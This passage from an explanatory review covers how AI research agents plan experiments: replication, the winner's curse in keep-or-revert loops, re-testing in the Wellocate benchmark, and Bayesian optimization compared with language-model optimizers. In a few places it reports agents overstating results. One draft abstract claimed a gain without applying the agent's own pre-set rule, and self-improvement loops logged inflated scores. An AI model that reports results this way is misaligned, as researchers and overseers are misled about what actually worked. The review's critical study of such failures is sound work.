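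A separate test shows that Flash could extract rules from the code but failed to apply them in its final answers. Before requesting any scores, it had to list the switches that become inactive under certain conditions. It identified all six rules correctly, and then rarely requested a score it could already infer. Yet all eight final submissions named a regression formula, and the formulas predicted different scores for settings that were identical under those rules. On average, these predictions differed by about a tenth of the response range. When the researchers made the predictions consistent afterwards, without new data, average recovery rose from 0.338 to 0.507.

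Once Flash wrote its own tables for these programs, seven of the eight tables obeyed every rule. These runs also allow a rough estimate of how much the rules contribute:

| Analysis of the same 22 scores | First set of four runs | Second set of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.509 | 0.350 |
| Gaussian process with the rules | 0.666 | 0.535 |
| Flash's own table | 0.710 | 0.617 |

Adding the rules to the Gaussian process closes about three quarters of the gap between it and Flash. In another test, the researchers gave fresh copies of the agent the 22 scores from the first set of runs and asked them to name a numerical method and supply its rules. The copies reached 0.682, nearly as good as the direct tables. So on these four programs, most of Flash's advantage seems to come from knowledge of inactive switches, which a standard method can use equally well if someone writes it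 down.

However, this can't explain the gain of 0.147, because none of the known rules applies to the twelve tasks that gain comes from. Each rule involves one of the two switches that the researchers added to turn four-switch programs into six-switch programs.

Flash must have had some other advantage there. It may know from its training how common methods behave, for example that blurring an image twice removes detail. It could also have run the same filters on an image it had made, because its Python sandbox included the scientific libraries that the programs use. That would fit the large gains on the two image tasks, but the study did not distinguish between these explanations. A useful next experiment would be to repeat the twelve tasks with the code hidden and the direct table still available.

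The results also come from a single model family, DeepSeek, which is not the strongest. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, models experimented so differently that DeepSeek's results are a poor guide to what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable would do. The tasks are also easier than real research. The factors are on-off switches, so an agent never has to choose levels or look for a peak between them. Each program always returns the same score for the same setting, so an agent never has to decide whether a difference is real or due to chance.

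### Predicting joint effects from single changes

The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, runs a platform called BroadBox on which agents experiment on partly hidden systems. Like WhatWorkedBench, it separates understanding from success. One of its aims is to measure whether an agent "discovered the rule or merely exploited a shortcut" (*About BroadBox*). *Science sandboxes for AI scientists* lists tasks ranging from worlds with invented rules, where the exact answer is known, to drug combinations that an automated laboratory tests on melanoma cells. In an example the Broad Institute gives to prospective task designers, an agent can test only a few of 48 small wells, each with a different drug treatment, and its predictions for the other wells show what it has learned.

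Notebooks published by the Broad Institute record how one agent, Claude Opus 5, decided whether to test combinations. It studied hidden networks in which each node can raise or lower others. It could force a node to its highest or lowest value and observe the other nodes. Forcing one node used one credit, and forcing two at once used three. Across three networks, the agent forced 47 different nodes but never two at once, although for each network it also had to predict the effect of forcing two at once.

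The agent reasoned that a joint experiment would use more resources than two single ones and provide no extra information. This is correct if the effects are additive. The agent took some care to make that plausible by converting the measurements from a logarithmic scale to one on which it expected the effects to add, but it didn't run the joint experiment that would have tested whether they do.

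The evidence in the notebook doesn't show whether nodes interact. In the first network, the agent forced one node high and then low, and found roughly opposite responses, with a correlation of 0.83. That supports a straight-line response to a single node, but doesn't show that the effects of different nodes add. For example, suppose the response is x + y + xy. With y at zero, setting x to +1 and −1 gives exactly opposite responses, +1 and −1. But setting both x and y to +1 gives 3, while adding their separate effects predicts 2.

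If the networks are additive, the agent's plan was efficient, and the prices encouraged it. The agent also tested other assumptions. In the third network, it used a model fitted to six nodes to predict what four others would do. The predictions were nearly useless, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.20, and the agent then stopped relying on the model for nodes it had not forced. In the first network, it spent part of its budget repeating single-node experiments, but it never bought an experiment that forced two nodes together.

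The benchmark petri-bench, described by Ning and colleagues, tests this skill directly. The agent investigates a simulation with hidden changes, and at the interaction level it must report the sign of a controlled contrast between two factors. The scoring also checks the experiments behind the answer, so an agent that guessed the sign from single-factor runs should not get full credit.

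## Repeating measurements under noise

The programs in WhatWorkedBench are free of noise, but training runs, laboratory tests and small sets of exam questions are not. An agent working with noisy measurements has to split its budget between trying new things and repeating old measurements.

### Replication, randomization and blocking

Replication means repeating a run at the same settings. It lets the experimenter estimate the noise and reduce its effect by averaging. The average of n runs has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single run, so halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

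Randomization guards against drifting conditions by using chance to assign treatments or order runs. Blocking means grouping runs that share a condition and comparing treatments within each group.

| Principle | In a field trial | In a training experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Several plots per treatment | Several seeds per version of the script |
| Randomization | Treatments assigned to plots by lot | Runs of both versions in shuffled order |
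| Blocking | Every treatment in each strip of similar soil | Both versions on the same hardware, data and seeds |

Blocking by seed helps if a seed that gives one version a high score also tends to give the other a high score. If each version's scores have variance σ² and the paired scores have correlation ρ, the average difference over n seeds has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. A correlation of 0.75 therefore cuts the number of runs needed to a quarter. The benefit may disappear if the change alters how the script uses its random numbers, because the same seed then no longer produces similar runs.

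Repeats count only if they are independent. Krishnamachari gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and calculates a tiny standard error from n = 1,000,000, when the experiment has n = 1. Similarly, in machine learning, scoring one trained network on 10,000 test examples measures that network precisely but provides only one observation of the method that trained it. Krishnamachari suggests at least 10 seeds, and preferably 30.

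### The best of fifty useless changes

Suppose an agent tries 50 changes that do nothing and runs each of them once. Each measured score is the same true score plus noise. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest of the 50 scores will be on average 2.25σ above the true score, and the change that produced it will look like an improvement. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The average apparent improvement grows slowly with the number of changes tried, from 1.54σ for 10 to 2.51σ for 100.

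If a training script's results have a standard deviation of 0.004, the best of the 50 would seem to gain 0.009, more than four times as much as a real improvement of 0.002.

A fresh run of the winner gives an unbiased estimate of its true score, because the new noise had no influence on the selection. Averaging the fresh reading with the original one leaves half of the bias, an excess of 1.12σ. With r fresh runs, the sound estimate is their average alone, which has a standard error of σ/√r. Choosing again among the fresh runs brings the bias back. If the agent re-runs its top five useless changes once each and reports the best new reading, it overstates the score by 1.16σ on average.

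A keep-or-revert loop repeats the same error throughout an overnight run. It compares each new reading with the best one so far, and after k earlier runs, a change that has no effect still has a 1/(k + 1) chance of producing the best reading. If the loop tries 50 such changes after a baseline run, it keeps 3.5 of them on average, so its log appears to show steady progress even though nothing has improved.

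The inflated record then makes real improvements harder to detect. If the record is 2.25σ too high, a change that improves the score by σ has only an 11% chance of beating it. Re-running the current version before every comparison raises that chance to 76%, but it doubles the number of runs, and the loop will then keep half of all useless changes.

Usually some changes do have an effect. If the changes' true effects have standard deviation τ, the winner's real advantage over the average change is its measured advantage multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²). This factor is a half when τ equals σ, and a tenth when τ is a third of σ.

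### How many repeats a difference needs

To compare two versions with n runs each, an experimenter needs the true difference δ to stand out from a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level,

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 (σ/δ)²

| True difference | Runs of each version | Time for both at 12 runs an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 40 minutes |
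| σ | 16 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| σ/2 | 63 | 10.5 hours |
| σ/4 | 252 | 42 hours |

The formula assumes that σ is known. An experimenter who has to estimate it from the same few runs needs five or six runs of each version for the case in the first row. The third row is the gain of 0.002 in a script with a σ of 0.004. Confirming that one change would take Karpathy's agent most of a night, enough time to try more than a hundred others. It is therefore reasonable to search with single runs and repeat only the changes that look best, as long as nobody treats the search scores as results.

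### What noise does to a self-improving loop

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much such scores differ from the true values. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for answering questions. In each round a model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. The noise comes from the choice of questions, so testing the winner on the same questions again would not remove it. Hu and Tang scored the final instructions on 600 other questions.

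The loop's own score ended 13 to 20 percentage points above the true accuracy with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. When a newer Qwen model started from an already good instruction and the loop used 16 questions, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on the other questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

More careful acceptance rules did not lead to better instructions. One rule selected a rewrite using half the questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Its final instructions scored 1.6 points lower than those of the simple loop, a difference within the noise. Using more questions helped on the task of sorting questions by type, where the smaller model's gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but not on school mathematics. In a separate prompt optimizer, a small question set did not harm the final result,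 perhaps because it allowed ten times as much search.

In these loops, repetition improved the accuracy of the reported gain more than the gain itself. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Hu and Tang tested instructions rather than training code, on models with at most 27 billion parameters, but the selection step is the same.

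Some harnesses separate the search for good results from the testing that supports a claim. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, for example, audits results on fresh seeds. An agent can also discover the noise itself. The agent in *Organon* re-ran the scoring program on a candidate recorded at 3.29, got 3.02, 3.02, 3.22 and 3.15, and concluded that a single run is a poor basis for ranking.

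### Wellocate: 60 measurements, 160,000 candidates

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, built a simulated laboratory called Wellocate to test how language models divide a budget of noisy measurements when they aren't told how. Each of the 160,000 candidates is a string of four letters from a 20-letter alphabet and has a hidden true value of at most 8.76. The agent orders four measurements in each of 15 rounds, 60 in all. Repeated readings of one candidate scatter randomly around its true value, and their standard deviation is 7.3% of the true value. At the end, the agent names one candidate and receives that candidate's true value as its score.

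Only the top 7% of candidates work. The simulator rejects orders for the others, and the agent must submit a replacement. After three rejected replacements, the agent loses the slot. About 15% of valid orders fail at random. The agent starts from a working candidate of medium quality and may order any candidate again.

The three landscapes are tables of true values. One is computer-generated. The other two come from laboratory measurements of the proteins GB1 and PhoQ, with the amino acid names scrambled so that a model can't answer from memory.

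Three scripted rules serve as comparisons. The guessing rule tries one-letter changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. The informed rule does the same but has information about which candidates work. The model-guided rule estimates how much each letter contributes, orders the candidates it predicts to be best, re-tests one leader per round and spends the last three rounds re-testing its top four.

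Karim and Keon split each agent's shortfall in two. Exploration loss is the gap between the best candidate in the landscape and the best one the agent measured. Selection loss is the gap between the best one it measured and the one it chose. These are the results on the generated landscape:

| | Share of re-tests | Exploration loss | Selection loss | Value of final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
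| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 |

The model-guided rule spent 38% of its slots on re-tests and reached 7.93, and the informed rule spent 23% and reached 8.00. Karim and Keon treat 24% to 38% as the standard for this landscape. By that standard, three models re-test far too much, one slightly too much and one too little.

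However, the share of re-tests does not predict the result well here. DeepSeek V3.1 re-tested 91% of the time and made the best choice of the five models. But a small neural network that Karim and Keon trained on similar landscapes re-tested only about 10% of the time, less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and still beat all five models on the landscape in the table. A low share of re-tests is therefore not necessarily a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro does have a problem with selection, though, since it based its final choice on a single reading in 78% of its campaigns.

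On the proteins, excessive re-testing is much more expensive:

| | GB1: re-tests | GB1: final choice | PhoQ: re-tests | PhoQ: final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 1.12 | 64% | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63% | 4.78 | 63% | 1.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 6.36 | 24% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 4.90 | 15% | 1.72 |
| Guessing rule | 1% | 6.09 | 1% | 2.05 |
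| Informed rule | 0% | 6.02 | 0% | 2.63 |
| Model-guided rule | 23% | 5.61 | 25% | 1.89 |

The right number of repeats depends on how close the best candidates are. On the generated landscape, the top ten lie within 0.32 noise standard deviations of the best, so a single reading can't rank them, and the guessing rule does best with one re-test per round. The top ten span 2.95 noise standard deviations on GB1 and 6.80 on PhoQ. On both, the guessing rule does best with no planned re-tests, and repeats start to improve its results only when the noise is about eight times as large on GB1 and four times as large on PhoQ. A fixed rule such as "always run three seeds" would be wrong on at least some of these landscapes.

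### Why the models repeat themselves

Noise explains only part of the re-testing. Karim and Keon made every reading exact without telling the three models that re-tested heavily. Depending on the model and the prompt, these models still spent between 52% and 97% of their slots on candidates they had already read successfully. In a separate one-round test, the researchers told the models that readings were exact, and 24% to 56% of their orders were still repeats. Noise raised this to between 62% and 95%, so the models do respond to noise, but they also tend to repeat measurements when doing so can't provide new information.

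The researchers then tried three aids on the generated landscape. A ledger listed each candidate's number of readings, average and standard error. A landscape note explained how the values are built and that working candidates cluster together. A menu listed ten untried candidates close to the agent's best ones.

| Change in share of re-tests (percentage points) | Ledger | Landscape note | Menu |
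|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +4.4 | −4.7 | −18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.9 | −0.5 | −26.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.8 | +1.5 | −31.4 |

This suggests that the models re-test because they run out of new candidates to propose. Without the menu, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per GB1 campaign. With the menu, their final choices on GB1 improved by more than three units. On the generated landscape, the two models found better candidates with the menu but chose less well among them, which roughly cancelled the benefit.

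Explaining the statistics made matters slightly worse. All three models re-tested more when the prompt gave the size of the noise and stated that averaging n readings divides the error by √n. In Liu and colleagues' simulated population, a cap on each purchase led an agent to buy sensible sample sizes, so there too a change to the environment worked without any explanation of the statistics.

A final round of checks would recover only part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's selection loss. The researchers replayed its campaigns with the last four orders replaced by re-tests of its top three candidates, which recovered 23% of the loss. Using the last two rounds for re-tests recovered 27%. They infer that candidates have to be re-tested throughout the campaign. This is plausible because the model ends with dozens of candidates measured only once, but the researchers did not test it.

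These results are for models without tools, which couldn't run code to fit a regression as a research agent normally can. Each agent's only memory was the history of its orders and readings in the prompt. Three of the models ran with reasoning switched off and two at the lowest setting. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash re-tested less but made worse final choices. The comparison also favours the guessing and informed rules, because the researchers set each rule's number of re-tests afterwards to whatever worked best on each landscape.

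In Wellocate, a new candidate costs the same as a repeat. In many laboratories a new candidate costs more because someone has to make it first, which would justify more repeats.

### One implementation of an idea

Rerunning a program with new seeds tests only that program, but a researcher may want to know whether the idea behind it is any good. Some of the researchers who built WhatWorkedBench studied this difference in *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). They wrote short specifications of ideas for improving a classifier, such as stopping training early or removing correlations between the inputs, and had a language model implement each idea many times in separate sessions. The study collected 3,048 attempts across 31 small data sets.

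In the largest part of the study, programs that faithfully implemented the same idea had accuracies with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. In each part, between 69% and 83% of programs scored exactly the same on all three seeds. Re-running one program with new seeds would therefore often have shown no noise, even though another faithful program could have scored a point higher or lower. Some of that spread is trivial, since in a typical example twelve programs differed by at most two of 160 test items.

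The researchers next simulated an automated research system that picks the idea with the best average score over five programs and keeps that idea's highest-scoring program. On new data, the kept programs beat the baseline by 0.48 points when the model worked under tight limits and by 0.80 when it worked more freely. Fresh implementations of the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. The kept programs were better than their ideas usually produce, not just lucky on the test, because the new data played no part in the selection.

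A few data sets account for most of the average gap, which was about 0.03 points or less on the median data set. The main tests also did not show that averaging over five programs led to a better choice of idea than judging by one. Implementation luck seems to matter a lot occasionally and hardly at all otherwise, at least for one family of models on small classification tasks.

Ning and colleagues also work out how to divide a budget between new programs and new seeds. The best number of seeds per program is

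K = (σ_seed / σ_program) √(cost of a program / cost of a seed)

Writing and checking a program took about three times as long as running a seed. A second seed would have been worthwhile only if writing and checking had taken roughly ten times as long as a run. When each run takes hours of training, writing the code takes relatively little time, so by the formula, new implementations are an even better use of time than extra seeds. The exception is an idea whose results vary mainly by seed, as they did for early stopping.

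A keep-or-revert loop normally tests each idea with one implementation and one seed. An idea logged as discarded may therefore be a good one that had a flawed implementation or an unlucky seed.

### Single runs in agent-written papers

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents produce 117 computer science papers and checked the experiments by hand. They classed 26% of Claude Code's papers as underpowered, 41% of Codex's and 82% of Kimi Code's. Papers could get that label for using a single seed, one small data set or one model size, so the share that relied on a single seed may be much lower. Limited computing power doesn't seem to explain the problem, since Codex's papers got no better reviews when it had eight faster processors. The models date from early 2026 or before.

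Readers often can't check how many seeds a system used. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public seeds or execution records, which are needed to reproduce a run. These figures measure only disclosure, so a system with unreleased seeds may still have used many.

Without repeated runs, a benchmark can't always distinguish good work from bad. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce results from 100 machine-learning papers, with at most one run per agent on each paper. In 76 runs, the agent carried out the right procedure but got a number outside the accepted range. The benchmark includes no human reproductions on the same hardware, so it can't separate the agent's errors from variation between seeds and machines.

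Agents can also run the right repeats and then ignore the results. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five agent-run studies, one of which tested whether adding text embeddings (numerical representations of text) improved a model's predictions. The agent had planned control runs with shuffled embeddings and with other random seeds, and written a rule in advance for when the gain would count. The controls changed the results as much as the real embeddings did. The draft's abstract presented the gain without applying the rule, and a reviewer marked this as the only critical fault in the five studies.

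## Searching for the best settings

After deciding how many runs to repeat, an agent must choose which settings to try in new runs. A keep-or-revert loop tries settings close to the best found so far. Statisticians have two more systematic methods: the response-surface method, from 1951, and Bayesian optimization, which is now the standard when each run takes a lot of time or money.

### Climbing a response surface

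With two factors, a response surface is like a landscape in which height is the score. The statistician George Box and the chemist K. B. Wilson developed a way to climb it while looking for the best conditions for chemical processes. They expected the method to work in other fields too, provided that experiments run in sequence and the error is fairly small (*On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions*, Box and Wilson, 1951). The motive, Box later explained in *Product Design with Response Surface Methods*, was that factory results often arrived within days, hours or even minutes, so it made little sense to plan everything at the start, when the experimenter knew least.

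The method has two stages, because far from a peak the ground is close to a plain slope, and near the peak it curves. In the first stage, the experimenter runs a small factorial design around the current settings, codes each factor as −1 or +1, and fits a first-order equation:

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here ŷ is the predicted response, and each coefficient from b₁ on is half of a main effect. For a given distance from the centre, the predicted response rises most if every factor moves in proportion to its coefficient. This direction is the path of steepest ascent. The experimenter makes a few runs along it, stops when the response no longer improves, and starts again from there.

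The textbook chapter *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* gives an example from chip manufacturing, where engineers want a plasma to etch material at about 1,000 ångströms per minute. They vary the gap between two electrodes and the power, with one run at each of the four combinations and four runs at the centre. The best of these eight runs reaches 890. The fitted equation is

ŷ = 758.75 − 66.25 × gap + 43.75 × power

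so the gap should shrink and the power should rise, by 0.66 coded units for each unit of gap. Three runs along this path give 845, 950 and 1,040, close to the predicted 854, 949 and 1,044. Both factors change in every step, and the engineers reach their target in 11 runs.

Near a peak, the first-order equation fails, because it has no term that lets the response rise and then fall. The second stage adds squares and products:

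ŷ = b₀ + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢᵢxᵢ² + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The last sum covers every pair of factors and represents their interactions. Two levels per factor can't determine the squares, and running every combination of three levels soon becomes too expensive. The usual solution is a central composite design. It combines a two-level factorial, repeated runs at the centre, and two axial runs for each factor, which move that factor alone up or down from the centre. As Altair's *Central Composite Design (CCD)* states, the total for k factors is

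2ᵏ + 2k + centre points

| Factors | Coefficients to estimate | Central composite design, with 4 centre runs | All combinations of three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 18 | 27 |
| 4 | 15 | 28 | 81 |
| 5 | 21 | 46 | 243 |
| 6 | 28 | 80 | 729 |

The coefficient counts and the last column come from NIST's *Response surface designs*. An agent that makes a hundred runs in a night could study six factors this way. An agent can also build the design in stages, which suits one that reads each result as it arrives. JMP's *Central Composite Design* describes starting with the factorial, adding centre runs to check whether the first-order equation fits, and adding the axial runs only if it doesn't.

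### A ridge that stops single changes

Suppose that the true response to two factors is

−(x² + y² − 1.8xy)

and the search starts at (5, 5), where the response is −5. The peak is at (0, 0), where it is 0. These are the responses at the starting point and its eight neighbours:

| | x = 4 | x = 5 | x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 6 | −8.8 | −7.0 | −7.2 |
| y = 5 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −7.0 |
| y = 4 | −3.2 | −5.0 | −8.8 |

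Changing either factor alone by 1 gives a score of −5 or −7, neither of which improves on the starting point, so a loop that keeps only improvements stops there. Lowering both factors by 1 together raises the score to −3.2. The starting point lies on a narrow ridge that runs diagonally to the peak, and the surface curves 19 times as sharply across the ridge as along it. Learning rate and network size could form such a ridge if larger networks need smaller learning rates.

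Smaller steps help, but with steps of 0.5 the loop still stalls at −1.25 after zigzagging down to (2.5, 2.5). Even with no noise, an agent that found the exact best value of each factor in turn would need 23 rounds of tuning to remove 99% of the initial shortfall.

The response-surface method handles the ridge easily. The four corners of the table are a factorial design, and both main effects are −2, so steepest ascent points straight down the diagonal. That is partly luck, because from a starting point beside the ridge it would mostly point towards the ridge rather than along it. But the corners average −7 while the centre gives −5, which shows that a first-order equation fits badly. With the four axial runs, the table is a complete central composite design with one centre run. If u and v are the distances of x and y from 5, the fitted quadratic is

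−5 − u − v − u² − v² + 1.8uv

Its slope is zero in both directions at u = v = −5, which corresponds to the true peak at (0, 0), so nine runs are enough to locate the peak.

This example makes the method look better than it usually would, because the true response is exactly quadratic and there is no noise, so the fit is accurate even at the predicted peak, far outside the tested region. If noise changed the estimated interaction from 1.8 to 1.9, the fit would put the peak at (−5, −5), where the true response is −5, no better than at the start. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.2 per run typically causes an error of that size. An experimenter would therefore move only part of the way toward the fitted peak, make a run there, and fit again.

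### Bayesian optimization

A quadratic equation can describe at most one peak, and a central composite design fixes its runs in advance. Bayesian optimization has neither restriction. It fits a flexible statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all results so far and uses it to choose the next run. For every untested setting, the model predicts the response and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A formula called the acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score. The method runs the setting with the highest score, then updates the model with the result.

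A common acquisition function is expected improvement:

EI(x) = average of max(0, response at x − best response so far)

Suppose the model predicts that setting A will beat the current best by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that setting B will fall short of it by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected improvement is 0.11 for A and 0.15 for B. The method therefore tries B, which has a worse predicted response but a better chance of a large improvement. A loop that always tries the most promising small change does not take uncertainty into account in this way.

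The comparisons with agents include two related methods. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) models which settings are typical of good results and which are typical of bad ones, then proposes settings that resemble the good ones. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, draws new settings from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that scored well. On the ridge above, the distribution would stretch along the diagonal, so the method would come to change both factors together.

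### Tuning Karpathy's training script

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested these methods on the training script from Karpathy's loop. They extracted 14 settings from it, 13 of them numerical, and set a range for each. Every method started from Karpathy's defaults, which score about 0.991, and had 24 hours of training time, enough for about 300 five-minute runs. They repeated each search with three seeds. Lower scores are better:

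| Method | What it could change | Average best score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Qwen3.5 27B) | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 0.0005 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Any code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
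| LLAMBO with Qwen3.5 27B | 14 settings | 0.9862 | 0.0041 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |

Within the fixed list of settings, the statistical methods clearly performed best. The plain agent in the last row barely improved on the defaults because its proposals hardly changed. On a scale where each factor's range is 1, its successive proposals were on average 0.057 apart, compared with 0.413 for TPE. LLAMBO, which replaces the statistical model with a language model, explored widely, but 48% of its runs crashed because the network didn't fit in memory. That was nearly as many as the 56% in random search. TPE learned to avoid such settings, and only 11% of its runs failed.

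This result is weak evidence about stronger agents, because the full-length agent searches restricted to the 14 settings all used small or mid-sized Qwen models with reasoning switched off and no tools. Claude Opus 4.6 was used only for code editing and in the hybrid. When it could edit code, its average was 0.0002 worse than TPE's, about a tenth of the standard error of that difference. This is better described as a tie, although Ferreira and colleagues write that it "still falls short" of TPE.

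In their hybrid, Centaur, CMA-ES proposes every configuration. A language model receives 30% of the proposals, along with the centre, size and shape of the distribution CMA-ES is sampling from. The model can replace each proposal it receives, and nearly always does. CMA-ES learns from the result either way. Over three runs each, Centaur with Opus 4.6 beat TPE by about twice the standard error, which is suggestive.

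It is less clear that the language model's knowledge produced the gain. In the one search that Ferreira and colleagues examine in detail, the model's proposals made up 32% of the runs but only 25% of the improvements, so they were less likely to help than proposals from CMA-ES. When a model with only 0.8 billion parameters handled a tenth of the runs, the score averaged 0.9744 over two searches, almost as good as with Opus 4.6. Replacing the same share of proposals with random changes would show how much of the gain comes from occasionally disturbing CMA-ES. Using the language model too much was harmful in any case. When Qwen3.5 27B handled 80% of the runs, the score worsened to 0.9902.

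### Shuffling the results

An agent can find good settings without learning anything from its experiments, if it already knows where to look. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested this in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* by giving agents false results. The agents had to find genes that affect a property of human cells when switched off. In each of five rounds, they chose 128 genes from more than 18,000. In one condition, they saw the true measurements after each round. In the other, the researchers shuffled the measurements so that each gene appeared with another gene's result.

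These are the average numbers of relevant genes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet found, next to the number that random choice would find:

| Data set | True results | Shuffled results | Random choice, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 23 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 | 33 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 | 34 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 33 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 33 |

Claude did much better than chance on three of the data sets, but apparently not because of anything it learned during the experiment. Two small open models showed no benefit from true results either. The test only counts successes, so the agents may still have picked different genes in the two conditions, reacting to the results in ways that didn't help.

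Gupta and colleagues also conclude that statistical methods beat the agents. For each data set in their gene experiments, the better of two statistical methods was compared with the small models, and it won nine of ten comparisons. One of these methods, a Gaussian process, found 148 genes on IL2 but only 23 on IFNG, fewer than chance. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more genes than either method on three of the five data sets.

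The newest model in the study, Claude 4 Sonnet, dates from 2025, and some later models clearly can use experimental results. In the newer WhatWorkedBench runs, for example, DeepSeek's V4 Flash predicted the results of untested settings better than a Gaussian process given the same measurements. But the shuffling test is easy to run and would be a useful control in any study that credits an agent's success to its experiments.

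### Where prior knowledge wins

In chemistry, the comparison gave the opposite result. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, used six published data sets in which chemists had measured the outcomes of hundreds or thousands of combinations of ingredients and conditions. In each campaign, the optimizer chose 20 combinations, one at a time, and looked up each result before choosing the next. The researchers tested 18 language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI against six versions of Bayesian optimization, running 20 campaigns for each.

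The best language models matched or beat Bayesian optimization on all five data sets with a single objective. One of these is uninformative because random choice also comes close to the maximum. The advantage was large on two harder data sets. In the hardest, each experiment combines one of 16 aryl halides, one of 24 additives, one of 4 ligands and one of 3 bases. Twenty experiments are too few to test each additive once, so a method with no prior information about the chemicals has little basis for choosing among them. A language model, however, was trained on text about many of them.

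Memorized data could explain part of the advantage, although the models also did well on a data set that was probably too recent to be in their training data. The task is also easier than most real ones, because the optimizer is allowed to raise the yield by choosing different starting materials, which changes the product. A chemist who needs a particular product can't do that.

Bayesian optimization kept its lead on the sixth data set, which involves a trade-off between wanted and unwanted products, little-studied chemistry, and inconsistent repeat measurements. MacKnight and colleagues still recommend it for problems with several objectives, continuous factors or unfamiliar chemistry.

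### Why the comparisons disagree

Box, in *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*, describes a game in which one player chooses a search method and the other chooses a surface to defeat it. Large interactions defeat one factor at a time, and many bumps defeat steepest ascent. A flat plane with a single point sticking out defeats a grid. The studies of agents differ in the same way:

| | Training script | Genes | Chemical reactions |
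|---|---|---|---|
| Search space | 14 factors, mostly numerical | One list of over 18,000 genes | 3 to 5 factors, mostly categories |
| Experiments | About 300 | 640 | 20 |
| Starting point | An expert's settings | None | None |
| Better method | Statistical | Statistical, against small models | Language model |

Useful prior knowledge probably matters most. A chemist's assistant can use it to choose which ligand to try first, but it rarely helps in choosing between learning rates of 0.031 and 0.036. Karpathy's defaults also contain much of what a language model knows about training, so every method in that study started with this knowledge and had mainly numerical adjustments left to make.

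Prior knowledge matters less as the budget grows. With 20 experiments, a statistical model has hardly any data, so a good first guess helps a lot. After 300, the statistical model has learned how the factors affect the result, and the first guess no longer matters much. Learning this takes more runs when there are more factors. A full quadratic in 14 factors has 120 coefficients, more than a night of runs could estimate, so it helps to know which factors to ignore. But more factors also make it harder for a language model to keep track of past results unaided, especially when the factors interact.

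The result also depends on the model. In the code-editing version of the training task, the average improved from 0.9910 with a tiny Qwen model to 0.9814 with a mid-sized one and 0.9770 with Opus 4.6. None of the three studies includes GPT-6 Astra or a Claude Fable model, which ran controlled experiments without being prompted to in Liu and colleagues' tests. The three studies' findings about weak agents may therefore be out of date, but the effects of budget and prior knowledge should hold for longer.

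### Giving the agent an optimizer

An agent can leave the statistics to a separate tool. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) presents Sara, an agent that can consult a Bayesian optimizer before every run. Sara can ask for suggestions, check how well the statistical model predicts, narrow the search region, or ignore the suggestions and test its own idea. The experiments mostly used Claude Opus 4.8, with ten repetitions.

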